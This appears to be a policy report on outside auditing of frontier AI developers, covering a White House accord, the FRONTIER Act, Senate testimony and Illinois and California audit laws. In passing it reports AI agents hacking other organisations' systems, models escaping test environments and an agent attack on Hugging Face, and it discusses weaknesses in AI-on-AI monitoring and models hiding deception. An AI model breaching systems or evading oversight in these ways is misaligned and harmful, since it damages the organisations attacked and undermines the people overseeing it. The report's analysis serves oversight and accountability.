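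To discover this weakness, the auditor would have to ask how much harm an agent could do in 72 hours. The answer depends on the agent's skills and permissions, so the auditor would need to test the model or at least see reliable test results. It would also need the records of alerts and some view of how much risk is acceptable. The third layer does not clearly call for this kind of risk assessment.

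The accord mentions only whether controls operate as designed. Auditors of companies' financial controls normally also examine whether a control is well designed, because a badly designed one can operate perfectly for years without preventing fraud.

The auditor's job can be read more broadly, but a company that chooses its own auditor can write the narrower question into the contract and still claim to have kept its promise. The first layer includes the aim that models should not hack other systems, so an auditor could argue that any control that lets them do so is not operating as intended. In December the White House described the auditor's job as monitoring "model safety", which also sounds broader.

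The narrower question of whether staff follow a company's safety commitments is still worth asking, because an auditor can often answer it from records without first settling a scientific dispute about how dangerous a model is. It is also the main gap in OpenAI's November programme, although OpenAI presents that programme as support for the accord. OpenAI and METR have agreed in principle to a second assessment, on monitoring, which may come closer to what the third layer requires.

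### What the accord leaves open

The accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports. The White House gave a few more details after officials met all six companies on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Question | The accord in September | Reported additions in December |
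|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies as an auditor? | An "independent" auditor or evaluator, with no definition | None |
| Who pays? | Not specified | Companies will "hire" an auditor, which suggests that they pay |
| What can the auditor see? | Not specified | None |
| What will the public see? | Auditors report to the board committee; no duty to publish | None |
| By when? | No dates | Auditor by 31 December 2026 |
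| What happens if controls fail? | The company should fix them; no penalty | None |

Anthropic's choice of Accenture's Faculty as its first embedded evaluator shows why the missing definition matters. Anthropic agreed to pay for the work, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. On the day Anthropic announced its choice, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter arguing that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers, according to The Standard's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture would probably fail that test, but it could still count as independent under the accord, which does not rule it out.

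The word "hire" in the December statement fits METR poorly, because METR refuses payment from the companies it assesses. The accord calls only for companies to work with an auditor or evaluator, so an unpaid one should qualify. Excluding a nonprofit because it refuses fees would be perverse, since that would favor firms that depend on fees from the companies they assess.

The scope of the audit is also uncertain. METR's September assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, for example, covered the model's ability to speed up AI research but not its alignment. That was a reasonable choice for one project. But if a company offered a single study like this as its audit under the accord, readers would learn little about most of the controls in the first layer.

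Companies must have an auditor by 31 December, but by then they need only announce how they will introduce the technical controls that monitor their models. Their minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. An auditor could therefore be under contract before there are finished controls to examine or a standard to judge them by. Starting early makes sense because a serious audit takes time to arrange, but meeting the auditor deadline will show only that a company has signed a contract.

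The accord also gives the auditor no power over a release. If the auditor reported that a company's monitoring did not work, the board committee would be expected to have it fixed. The company could keep using the model in the meantime, and the public might never hear about the problem.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, might have some power to enforce the accord. It has often treated a company's broken public promises as deception, so a company that falsely told customers an independent auditor had approved its controls would risk legal action. The FTC has opened an investigation of AI companies, but there is no sign that it plans to enforce the accord in this way, and it is hard to prove that a company has broken a vague promise.

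### Why the administration wanted a voluntary accord

In the summer before the accord, three of its six signatories disclosed serious incidents. Anthropic reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta reported models that reached beyond their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. These incidents probably explain why the first layer mentions hacking by models as well as the more familiar danger of people using models to make weapons.

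The administration wanted to respond without regulating. Trump called the accord "morally binding", praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing" and compared the document to a constitution. The vice president said that day that the administration preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

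Fear of losing to China was part of the reason. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," Trump said at the signing, adding that there would probably be no second place. He has argued that a slowdown could give Chinese companies an advantage. This is an argument against stopping development, but a much weaker one against audits, because an auditor can examine a company's controls while the company keeps working. An audit would slow the company only if it found something that needed fixing first, and then the delay might be worthwhile.

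The accord also suited companies with very different views. Amodei, who wants the industry to slow down, told reporters it was only "a start". Zuckerberg called it a significant step that should give people more confidence in the technology. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and, according to Basu, treated the matter as settled. Amodei and Sacks could hardly have agreed on a detailed law, but both could welcome a one-page accord that left the difficult questions open.

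The signatories also agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. This leaves room for compulsory audits, including those in bills that members of Congress had already introduced, but it sets no date or condition for a law. "These steps" also include the third layer as written. If Congress copied that layer unchanged, companies would be legally required to find out whether their controls operate as intended, but perhaps not whether those controls are good enough.

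### What the signatories have done

Anthropic and OpenAI have done the most, by agreeing to give METR and several other evaluators access. But as far as is known, neither company has said which of its evaluators, if any, will audit all the controls the accord covers.

**Google** took part in METR's joint pilot, but that was months before the accord, and METR did not aim to audit each of Google's controls. Google is not known to have announced that it has since hired an auditor or set up a board committee for this purpose.

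**Meta** was in the same pilot and has a similar public record. Zuckerberg said at the signing that the accord was a starting point for industry-wide standards. No auditor, terms of access or plan to publish the findings is publicly known.

xAI was not among the four companies in METR's published report, and there is no known announcement of an auditor for it, so it seems to have further to go than Google or Meta. The White House listed SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, instead of xAI among those at the December meeting. It is unclear which company's board is supposed to supply the independent committee.

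**Nvidia** also has no known auditor. Its case is unusual because it mainly sells chips that other companies use to train models, although it develops models too. The accord's controls apply to training and deploying frontier models, so an auditor would first have to establish which parts of Nvidia's business they cover. As far as is known, Nvidia has not publicly explained how it interprets its commitment.

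Any of these four companies may have hired an auditor without announcing it, and they had until the end of December to hire one, so their silence does not show that they have broken the accord. But more than two months after the signing, outsiders could not identify any new auditor at the companies where the accord could have made the most difference.

### Jay Clayton's task force and the missing standards

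On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with three other officials, including the chairman of the FTC. ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reproduces Trump's announcement, which directs the group to coordinate the government's work on AI and its dealings with companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. The announcement does not mention auditors or evaluators.

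The task force's main known contribution to outside auditing was getting the companies to accept dates at the meeting of 3 December. This was useful because it made it possible to tell whether a company is late. The companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of December, but made a weaker commitment on board oversight, saying only that they "will aim to" have their board committees meet by 31 January to review compliance. The task force is not known to have approved any auditors, defined independence or set minimum terms of access.

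Clayton has opposed a pause in AI development and said that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harm from AI. According to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he compared the government's task to promoting aviation and safety together, and to his own work at the Securities and Exchange Commission, where he promoted investment while protecting investors. Both comparisons count against relying on a voluntary accord, because American airliners need government certification before they carry passengers, and companies listed on American stock exchanges must by law have outside auditors.

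Under the accord, the companies are to meet regularly to establish joint standards and best practices, but as far as is known, they had not published any by early December. Andrew Freedman, head of the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC in October that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic would find it "really difficult" to work out how to engage with evaluators on their own.

The minimum standards due on 31 January may fill part of the gap. But the White House called them "internal standards", and it is unclear whether all six companies will share one set or each will write its own. If they write their own, a company with easy rules could get a better audit result than a stricter rival, and customers could not easily tell that the rules were different.

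The task force also has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Counting from Trump's announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the companies' last deadline. It would be a natural place to list which companies had hired an auditor and on what terms, but the task force has made no known commitment to include this.

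## Congress and the case for and against compulsory outside testing

The White House accord cannot force a company to accept an auditor, but Congress could do so by law. By December 2026, members of both parties had proposed several ways to do this. The most detailed proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest AI companies to hire licensed evaluators and give them access to company records. It was still in committee when Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and one of its two main authors is now rewriting it.

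### What only a law can supply

A contract binds only a company that signs it. Microsoft and Amazon did not join the accord, and any company in METR's joint pilot could have left without the public knowing. A law could impose the same duty on every developer above a certain size.

Congress could also give evaluators a legal right of access. Common Dreams quotes two experts who wrote that the only people known to have examined the Hugging Face attack "did so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent." The experts want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony after serious incidents. Investigators with that power could have examined OpenAI's safeguards, which the examiners' agreement with the company excluded.

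Evaluators and employees also need protection. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to METR, but if it changed its mind and dismissed an employee for doing so, the employee would have little recourse. A law could forbid retaliation and let the employee sue. It could also impose consequences for a bad result, such as a fine or an order to stop using the model.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill grew out of one part of a discussion draft published in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* calls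 that draft the most serious bipartisan effort yet at comprehensive AI legislation.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier adds to the duties of the one before.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents to the government within 72 hours |
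| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance with it |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier to assess continuously whether its safeguards are adequate |

The auditor and the verifier have different jobs. If a company set a 72-hour deadline for reviewing alerts, the auditor would report whether staff met it, and the verifier would judge whether it was short enough. The accord does not clearly assign anyone to make that judgement.

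Under the bill, a model's safeguards are adequate if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. This definition is awkward because evaluators like METR know how to measure what an agent can do, but not benefits such as how many diseases it might help to cure. A company could also justify a serious danger by promising enormous benefits.

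Companies would choose and pay both kinds of evaluator. An auditor and its client could not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the result. A verifier would also need a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to find it independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would revoke the licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the company had failed to fix it.

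The access provisions go well beyond anything OpenAI has agreed to. Companies would have to give evaluators timely access to all the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. For verifiers, this explicitly includes whatever they need to assess the company's internal use of its models. Companies could impose security rules, such as requiring evaluators to read documents on the premises. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after a serious incident, so OpenAI could not have limited the inquiry into July's attack to the agents' behaviour.

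A verifier would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The company would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It could remove trade secrets, security details and a few other kinds of information, but would have to describe and justify each deletion. Officials could ask the Under Secretary to review any deletion. Anthropic could probably still have redacted much of METR's November assessment as trade secrets, but the government could have read the whole report.

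A company that refused access would face a fine of up to $1 million a day. The largest developers could afford that for a long time, but the attorney general could also ask a court to order them to comply. In an emergency, the secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Violating such an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

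The bill is much weaker between those two extremes. If a verifier found a serious but not imminent danger, the company would have 14 days to report what it had done or planned to do about it. The verifier would then say whether that was enough, but the bill does not clearly require the company to carry out the verifier's recommendations. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers and supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early.

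The FRONTIER Act would protect evaluators much better than employees. A licensed verifier would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The June draft contained strong protections for whistleblowers across the industry, but *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that the Act omits them. OpenAI would have to let a verifier interview its engineers, but the bill would not stop it from dismissing an engineer for cooperating too fully.

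Even if Congress acted quickly and the bill became law in March 2027, some of the largest companies might not hire a licensed verifier until late 2028. The licensing rules would be due in September 2027, and these companies would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier.

### Rival plans

Anthropic asked for stronger government powers in June. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a qualified third party test every model above a set level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the results showed unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release.

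Amodei compared this to the certification of aircraft. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the plan would let the government act before a danger became imminent. But the plan's blocking power applies to release, and a model that automates research can do most of its work inside the company. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are better in this respect because they also cover development and internal use. A good law would let the government act before a danger is imminent, and would cover development and internal use as well as release.

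OpenAI came out in favour of compulsory audits in September, when a senior executive endorsed the plan for third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company had already published a blueprint for federal rules that included outside audits. So the two companies that have given evaluators the most access both want the law to require outside evaluation, although they favour different versions of the requirement.

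Other members of Congress want the government to do the testing itself. A 2025 bill by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, developers would have to hand over whatever the programme requested, including code, training data and model weights. They could not release an advanced system without complying, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. The bill's text on Congress.wiki also provides for independent third-party assessments "to the extent feasible", so outside evaluators would have a smaller role than under the FRONTIER Act.

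More proposals followed the Hugging Face attack. *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (Henrys) describes a bipartisan bill to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down models that have escaped control. It also reports that Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wanted the National Security Agency to test the most powerful models before release. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework for regulation that included federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

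Government testers would depend on politicians rather than on fees from the companies they test, so an administration could go easy on a friendly company or punish a critical one. Amodei's plan calls for safeguards against this.

### What METR and Apollo told the Senate

Two heads of evaluation organisations testified on 30 September. Chris Painter, METR's president, told a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley that agents now do too much, too fast, for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

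*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Painter urged companies and the government to publish more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work, and incidents in which agents misbehave. This was a modest request. Compulsory disclosure would give METR more evidence and make it harder for a company to redact facts about an incident, but METR would still need permission to check from inside the company whether the disclosures were complete.

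Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research was more worried about time. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), he argued that capabilities are outpacing alignment. Among other examples, he cited a test in which Claude had to speed up the code for training a small model. Claude made the code three times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. He warned that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse and urged Congress to act before models learn to hide their deception. If he is right, a law that gives evaluators access inside AI companies in 2028 could come too late for some of their methods to work.

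Hawley wanted to make developers liable for the harm their products cause, as other manufacturers are. Liability would give companies a reason to pay for good evaluations, but also to avoid written findings that a plaintiff could use in court. Liability would therefore work better with compulsory audits than in place of them. Blumenthal dismissed the accord as unenforceable, and Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said voluntary measures were not enough. The senators did not agree on what to do next.

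### The arguments against compulsion

Many opponents fear that the United States would lose its lead to China. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, warned against adopting the "command and control policies of Europe" (The Independent, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress*). An American law would bind American companies but not their Chinese rivals. If American companies fell behind while waiting for tests, the most dangerous models would belong to Chinese companies, where American evaluators would have no access.

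This is a serious objection to any law that makes a company wait for permission. It is much weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which lets companies release models without anyone's approval. That reply is fairly secure because it rests on the text of the bill. The objection is harder for supporters of Anthropic's plan to answer, because nobody has run such a system for frontier AI and the length of the delay is a guess.

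Smaller companies could suffer more. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* describes a hypothetical city where only three firms can inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. The shortage of inspectors would work like a ban on building. A start-up could run out of money waiting for an evaluator, while Google could afford to wait.

Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the bill, replies in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that it focuses on only a handful of companies. The thresholds support him, since a company must spend $1 billion to enter even the middle tier. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that an audit of moderate depth would cost at least $1 million. Three annual audits at $1 million each would cost 0.3 per cent of that threshold.

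The shortage of evaluators is a better argument against compulsory testing than the cost, since METR already struggles to hire. The bill also handles the shortage badly, because the countdown to the deadline would start for all the largest companies as soon as one licensed verifier had room for a single client. Congress could fix this by starting the countdown only when there were enough verifiers for every company that needed one.

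The most convincing objection is that the methods are immature. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised OpenAI's blueprint because its audits and severe-risk evaluations depend on methods that do not yet exist. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very difficult to be sure that results are informative beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that moving from a single model to systems of many agents adds more sources of error. If a law required verdicts that nobody could reliably give, official approval might reassure the public about a dangerous model.

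Fathom answers that the FRONTIER Act does not write any one test into law. Competing verifiers would propose their own methods, and the government could revoke a licence when a method became obsolete. The design is sensible, but this market for verifiers does not exist, so Fathom is predicting how it would work.

The evidence better supports a narrower reply, that compulsory access would be useful even with today's methods. METR and Redwood have found real weaknesses in companies' monitoring within weeks. Auditors can also check whether a company follows its own rules without determining how dangerous its models are. The objection therefore applies mainly to the bill's verdict on adequacy, and Congress could begin with access and compliance audits while the science improves.

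Large companies might also capture the system. OpenAI's lobbyists have backed parts of the bill, and a company with hundreds of lawyers may welcome rules that a smaller rival would struggle to follow. A verifier that depends on a few rich clients may avoid upsetting them. The sponsors propose to address these risks with conflict-of-interest rules and an annual report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, on the verifiers' independence and the barriers facing new verifiers.

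These measures are reasonable but untested, and the bill would let a company replace a verifier whose reports it disliked. A simpler remedy would be for the Under Secretary to assign verifiers to companies and collect the fees. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants compulsory government review and has said third-party audits alone are not enough.

Companies also fear for their trade secrets. An evaluator might carry a training method from one company to another, and a foreign spy who obtained the government's collection of full reports would learn where the largest American developers are weakest. The bill would let companies restrict copying and note-taking, and would exempt verifiers' reports from freedom-of-information requests. The record so far is mildly encouraging, since METR has handled confidential information from several rival companies without a known leak, despite the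 theft of one of its keys. But METR is small and careful, and a market of many verifiers would be harder to secure.

### Preemption and the split among supporters

A federal law can override, or preempt, state laws on the same subject. Amuse on X notes that in December 2025 the White House called for a national framework to replace the many state rules. The president's executive order that month could direct federal agencies to pressure the states, but only Congress or a court can override a state's law. Supporters of regulation could therefore offer preemption in exchange for federal requirements.

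The FRONTIER Act would set a federal standard for AI developers and, in return, stop states from imposing their own duties on them in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reports. States could still protect children, enforce general laws and set rules for the AI they buy. State attorneys general could receive reports and sue companies under the federal law. The sponsors say a uniform standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that the sponsors' summary names laws in California, New York and Illinois that the bill would displace.

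A single standard would let an evaluator do one thorough audit instead of several overlapping ones, which matters when so few people can do the work. But the bill offers the states a poor exchange. It sets no later start date for preemption, so states would apparently lose their powers at once, while the first federal audits would not be due for a year.

Preemption would also cover anyone who builds an AI model, whereas the federal duties would apply only above the computing and spending thresholds. The Under Secretary could raise those thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing, neither the states nor the Under Secretary could make them accept an audit until Congress passed another law.

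Trahan is now rewriting the bill to override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The audit requirement would make work like METR's November assessment of Anthropic compulsory.

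Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. His reluctance is understandable, since states could again add their own rules, which would end the uniform standard. Trahan's version is better for outside evaluation, because a weak federal audit would no longer prevent a state from requiring a stronger one. But she may lose Republican votes she needs with it.

### After the elections

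Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. Keith expects Frank Pallone of New Jersey to replace the Republican Brett Guthrie in January as chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which is handling the FRONTIER Act (*Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, 2026).

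In the Senate, Cantwell is the obvious candidate to replace Cruz at the Commerce Committee. That would remove a prominent opponent of regulation, but it could also change who does the testing. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, she argued that the national laboratories and other federal experts should lead the testing. The House could therefore pass a bill that relies on private verifiers, while the Senate could pass one that relies on government testers. The two approaches could be combined if the government did the secret weapons-related tests and verifiers examined the companies.

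The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse, so Trahan would have to reintroduce hers. Democrats could pass it in the House on their own, but in the Senate they would normally need at least four Republican votes to reach the 60 required to end debate. Hawley and Mike Rounds of South Dakota are possible allies. Rounds and Cantwell pressed the administration in November for stronger defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks (*US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences*, 2026).

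The companies will try to shape the result. Amodei promised in June that Anthropic would put substantial money behind its testing proposal, and OpenAI is already lobbying on the FRONTIER Act. Their support may persuade some Republicans. But OpenAI endorsed a bill that would have displaced state audit laws, and it might be less keen on one that let the states go further.

President Trump could also veto a bill, and he has made clear he prefers the companies to police themselves. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. A compulsory audit law in 2027 therefore probably depends on Trump's consent, and preemption is the part of the bargain he has most wanted.

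## State laws that require or register outside auditors

Illinois already has a law of the kind Congress is debating. It will require the largest AI developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes this requirement as a first for the United States. California passed two laws in September 2026 that set standards for AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI and complained that the company had not answered his questions about its incidents.

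### Earlier bills that lost their audits

California's legislature first voted for compulsory audits in 2024. Senate Bill (SB) 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and its final text would have required their developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security while smaller ones proved just as dangerous. His veto message did not object to audits.

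California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. A version from that summer would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. New York's RAISE Act also required an annual outside audit when its sponsors introduced it in 2025, but the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December did not. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither state now requires independent audits.

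Judging by the order of events, the sponsors probably dropped the audit requirements to get their bills signed after SB 1047 was defeated. SB 53 still requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but a developer that uses none could apparently comply by saying so.

### What passed in 2026

SB 315 had sponsors from both parties and passed the Illinois Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July, just before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the attack cannot explain the support. One likely reason for the support is that the bill added fairly little to existing requirements. California already required large developers to publish safety frameworks, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the new duty as showing that those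 processes work as intended.

Newsom signed California's SB 813 and Assembly Bill (AB) 1405 on 9 September. The table compares the three laws.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | Yes, every year | No | No |
| Who counts as independent? | Auditor and developer have no financial interest in each other; the fee does not depend on the result | An auditor free from the developer's control; market-rate fees allowed if they do not depend on the result | An auditor with no interest or relationship likely to impair its judgement, and no role in the work it audits |
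| What can the auditor see? | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents | Not specified | Not specified |
| What becomes public? | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days | The state's criteria for approving auditors | Details about the auditor, but not its reports |
| Who enforces it? | The attorney general, with fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | A state agency, which can withdraw its approval | A state agency, which can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case for prosecution |
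| Main date | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |

### What an Illinois auditor can do

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and responds to incidents. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially followed the framework.

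The framework must cover the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight, so an Illinois auditor can examine dangers that arise long before a public release. But the developer chooses its own safeguards and danger thresholds, and the auditor's main task is to check whether the developer follows them, not whether they are strict enough. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, which may give a determined auditor room to criticise a badly designed safeguard.

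The law gives the auditor a strong right to see documents, but it is vague about other kinds of access. It entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" without expressly mentioning interviews or tests of a model. The federal FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would cover records, staff and systems. A developer could argue that "materials" does not include interviews with staff. The auditor could reply that it has to judge whether senior staff have enough authority, and cannot do that without talking to them.

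Developers can also make the auditor read documents on the developer's premises and restrict copying and note-taking. This protects trade secrets, but an auditor without good notes will struggle to defend a critical finding if the developer disputes it months later.

Developers may not punish staff who work on safety risks for reporting a serious danger or a violation to the state, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but this protection does not cover reports to the auditor. Unless another law protects her, an engineer who tells the auditor about a skipped test could be at greater risk of punishment than one who tells the attorney general. OpenAI's dismissals in October are a good reason for the legislature to protect reports to auditors too.

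In Illinois, the developer publishes the report but can first remove trade secrets and information that could harm security or public safety. It must describe and justify each redaction. The attorney general also receives the redacted version, and the law's provision for further access on request refers to a report "with redactions" too. The attorney general, who enforces the law, may therefore be unable to tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides a violation without obtaining the original another way, such as through a lawsuit. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would read the full report.

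The fines are small for companies of this size. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of revenue for a developer at the revenue threshold, and the attorney general cannot use the law to halt the use of a model. A developer would probably worry more about the publicity from a bad report. Developers could also comply by meeting a federal audit requirement that is at least as strict, so Congress could replace the Illinois audit without weakening it. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would override the Illinois audit whether or not a federal requirement was as strict.

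### Preparing for a first audit

Suppose a developer earned $800 million in 2026 and has trained a model above the computing threshold. By 1 January 2027 it must file a statement with the state's emergency management agency, naming its contacts and main owners, and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. If it fails to do so, it can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

The developer must publish its framework and start following it by 1 January 2028. Its duty to hire an auditor begins the same day, but the law sets no deadline for finishing the first audit. Because the duty is annual, the developer probably has to hire an auditor during 2028. The first report could arrive in 2029, once the auditor has some months of the developer's practice to examine.

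The developer must find an auditor with experience working with specialists in frontier AI safety, who are few. It must check that neither side owns shares in the other and agree a fee that does not depend on the findings. It must also collect its unredacted framework, its risk assessments and incident reports, and records of what its staff actually did.

Suppose the framework forbids staff to use a new model until it has passed tests for dangerous capabilities. The auditor compares the dates for 12 models and finds that staff started using two before they had passed. If the auditor considers these lapses material, its report must describe them, give the developer's explanation and recommend improvements. If the developer receives the report on 1 March 2029, it must publish the redacted version by 31 March. The attorney general could sue the developer for failing to follow its framework.

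The developer could instead prevent future violations by weakening the rule. It could allow staff to use a model for two weeks before testing finishes, publish the change with a justification, and pass the next audit without testing any model sooner. The public would at least know that it had relaxed the rule and what reason it gave. Illinois would need to set its own minimum safeguards to prevent such a change.

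### California's voluntary system

SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires California's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Approved organisations will report each year on their methods and any changes in funding that affect their independence.

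The law explicitly does not require any developer to hire one of these organisations. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". The law also gives auditors no right to see a developer's records, so the two sides would still have to negotiate access.

Earlier versions of SB 813 were more ambitious. The January 2026 version would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). That analysis lists Fathom, a supporter of the FRONTIER Act, as the bill's source. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an even earlier version, under which certification might have protected developers from lawsuits over their models.

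Legal protection would have given developers a strong reason to seek an audit and an equally strong one to choose a lenient auditor. Under the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm caused by AI. A developer could use a favourable audit to show that it had been careful, and the person suing it could presumably use an unfavourable one against it. Voluntary audits might therefore attract mainly companies that expect to do well.

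Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must register with the state before they audit the controls that a company needs to comply with California law. This rule would probably cover a check on whether a developer followed its SB 53 framework. It probably would not cover METR's November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because that study did not assess compliance.

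California's test of independence is broader than Illinois's because it also excludes auditors whose business relationships would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic, for example, might not count as a "financial interest" under Illinois law, but Accenture could find California's test harder to pass. Nobody has yet applied either law to a real case.

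Legislators softened AB 1405 before passing it. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law only forbids individuals to seek or accept such a job during the audit, although it also bars people from auditing something they recently worked on. The looser job rule makes it easier to recruit safety researchers, who may want to work for a developer later, but it gives auditors who hope to join the company soon after the audit a reason to be lenient. Legislators also delayed the register from 2027 to 2029.

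Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards, which should help large accounting firms enter the market. These firms are used to checking whether a company follows its procedures, but they would still need people who understand frontier models to judge the evidence behind a technical claim.

California's AB 1405 requires an audit report to list its limitations, including any material gaps in the auditor's access. The report goes to the audited company, but the bill does not require the company to publish it. Apollo Research negotiated the right to tell the public about similar limitations in its work at OpenAI.

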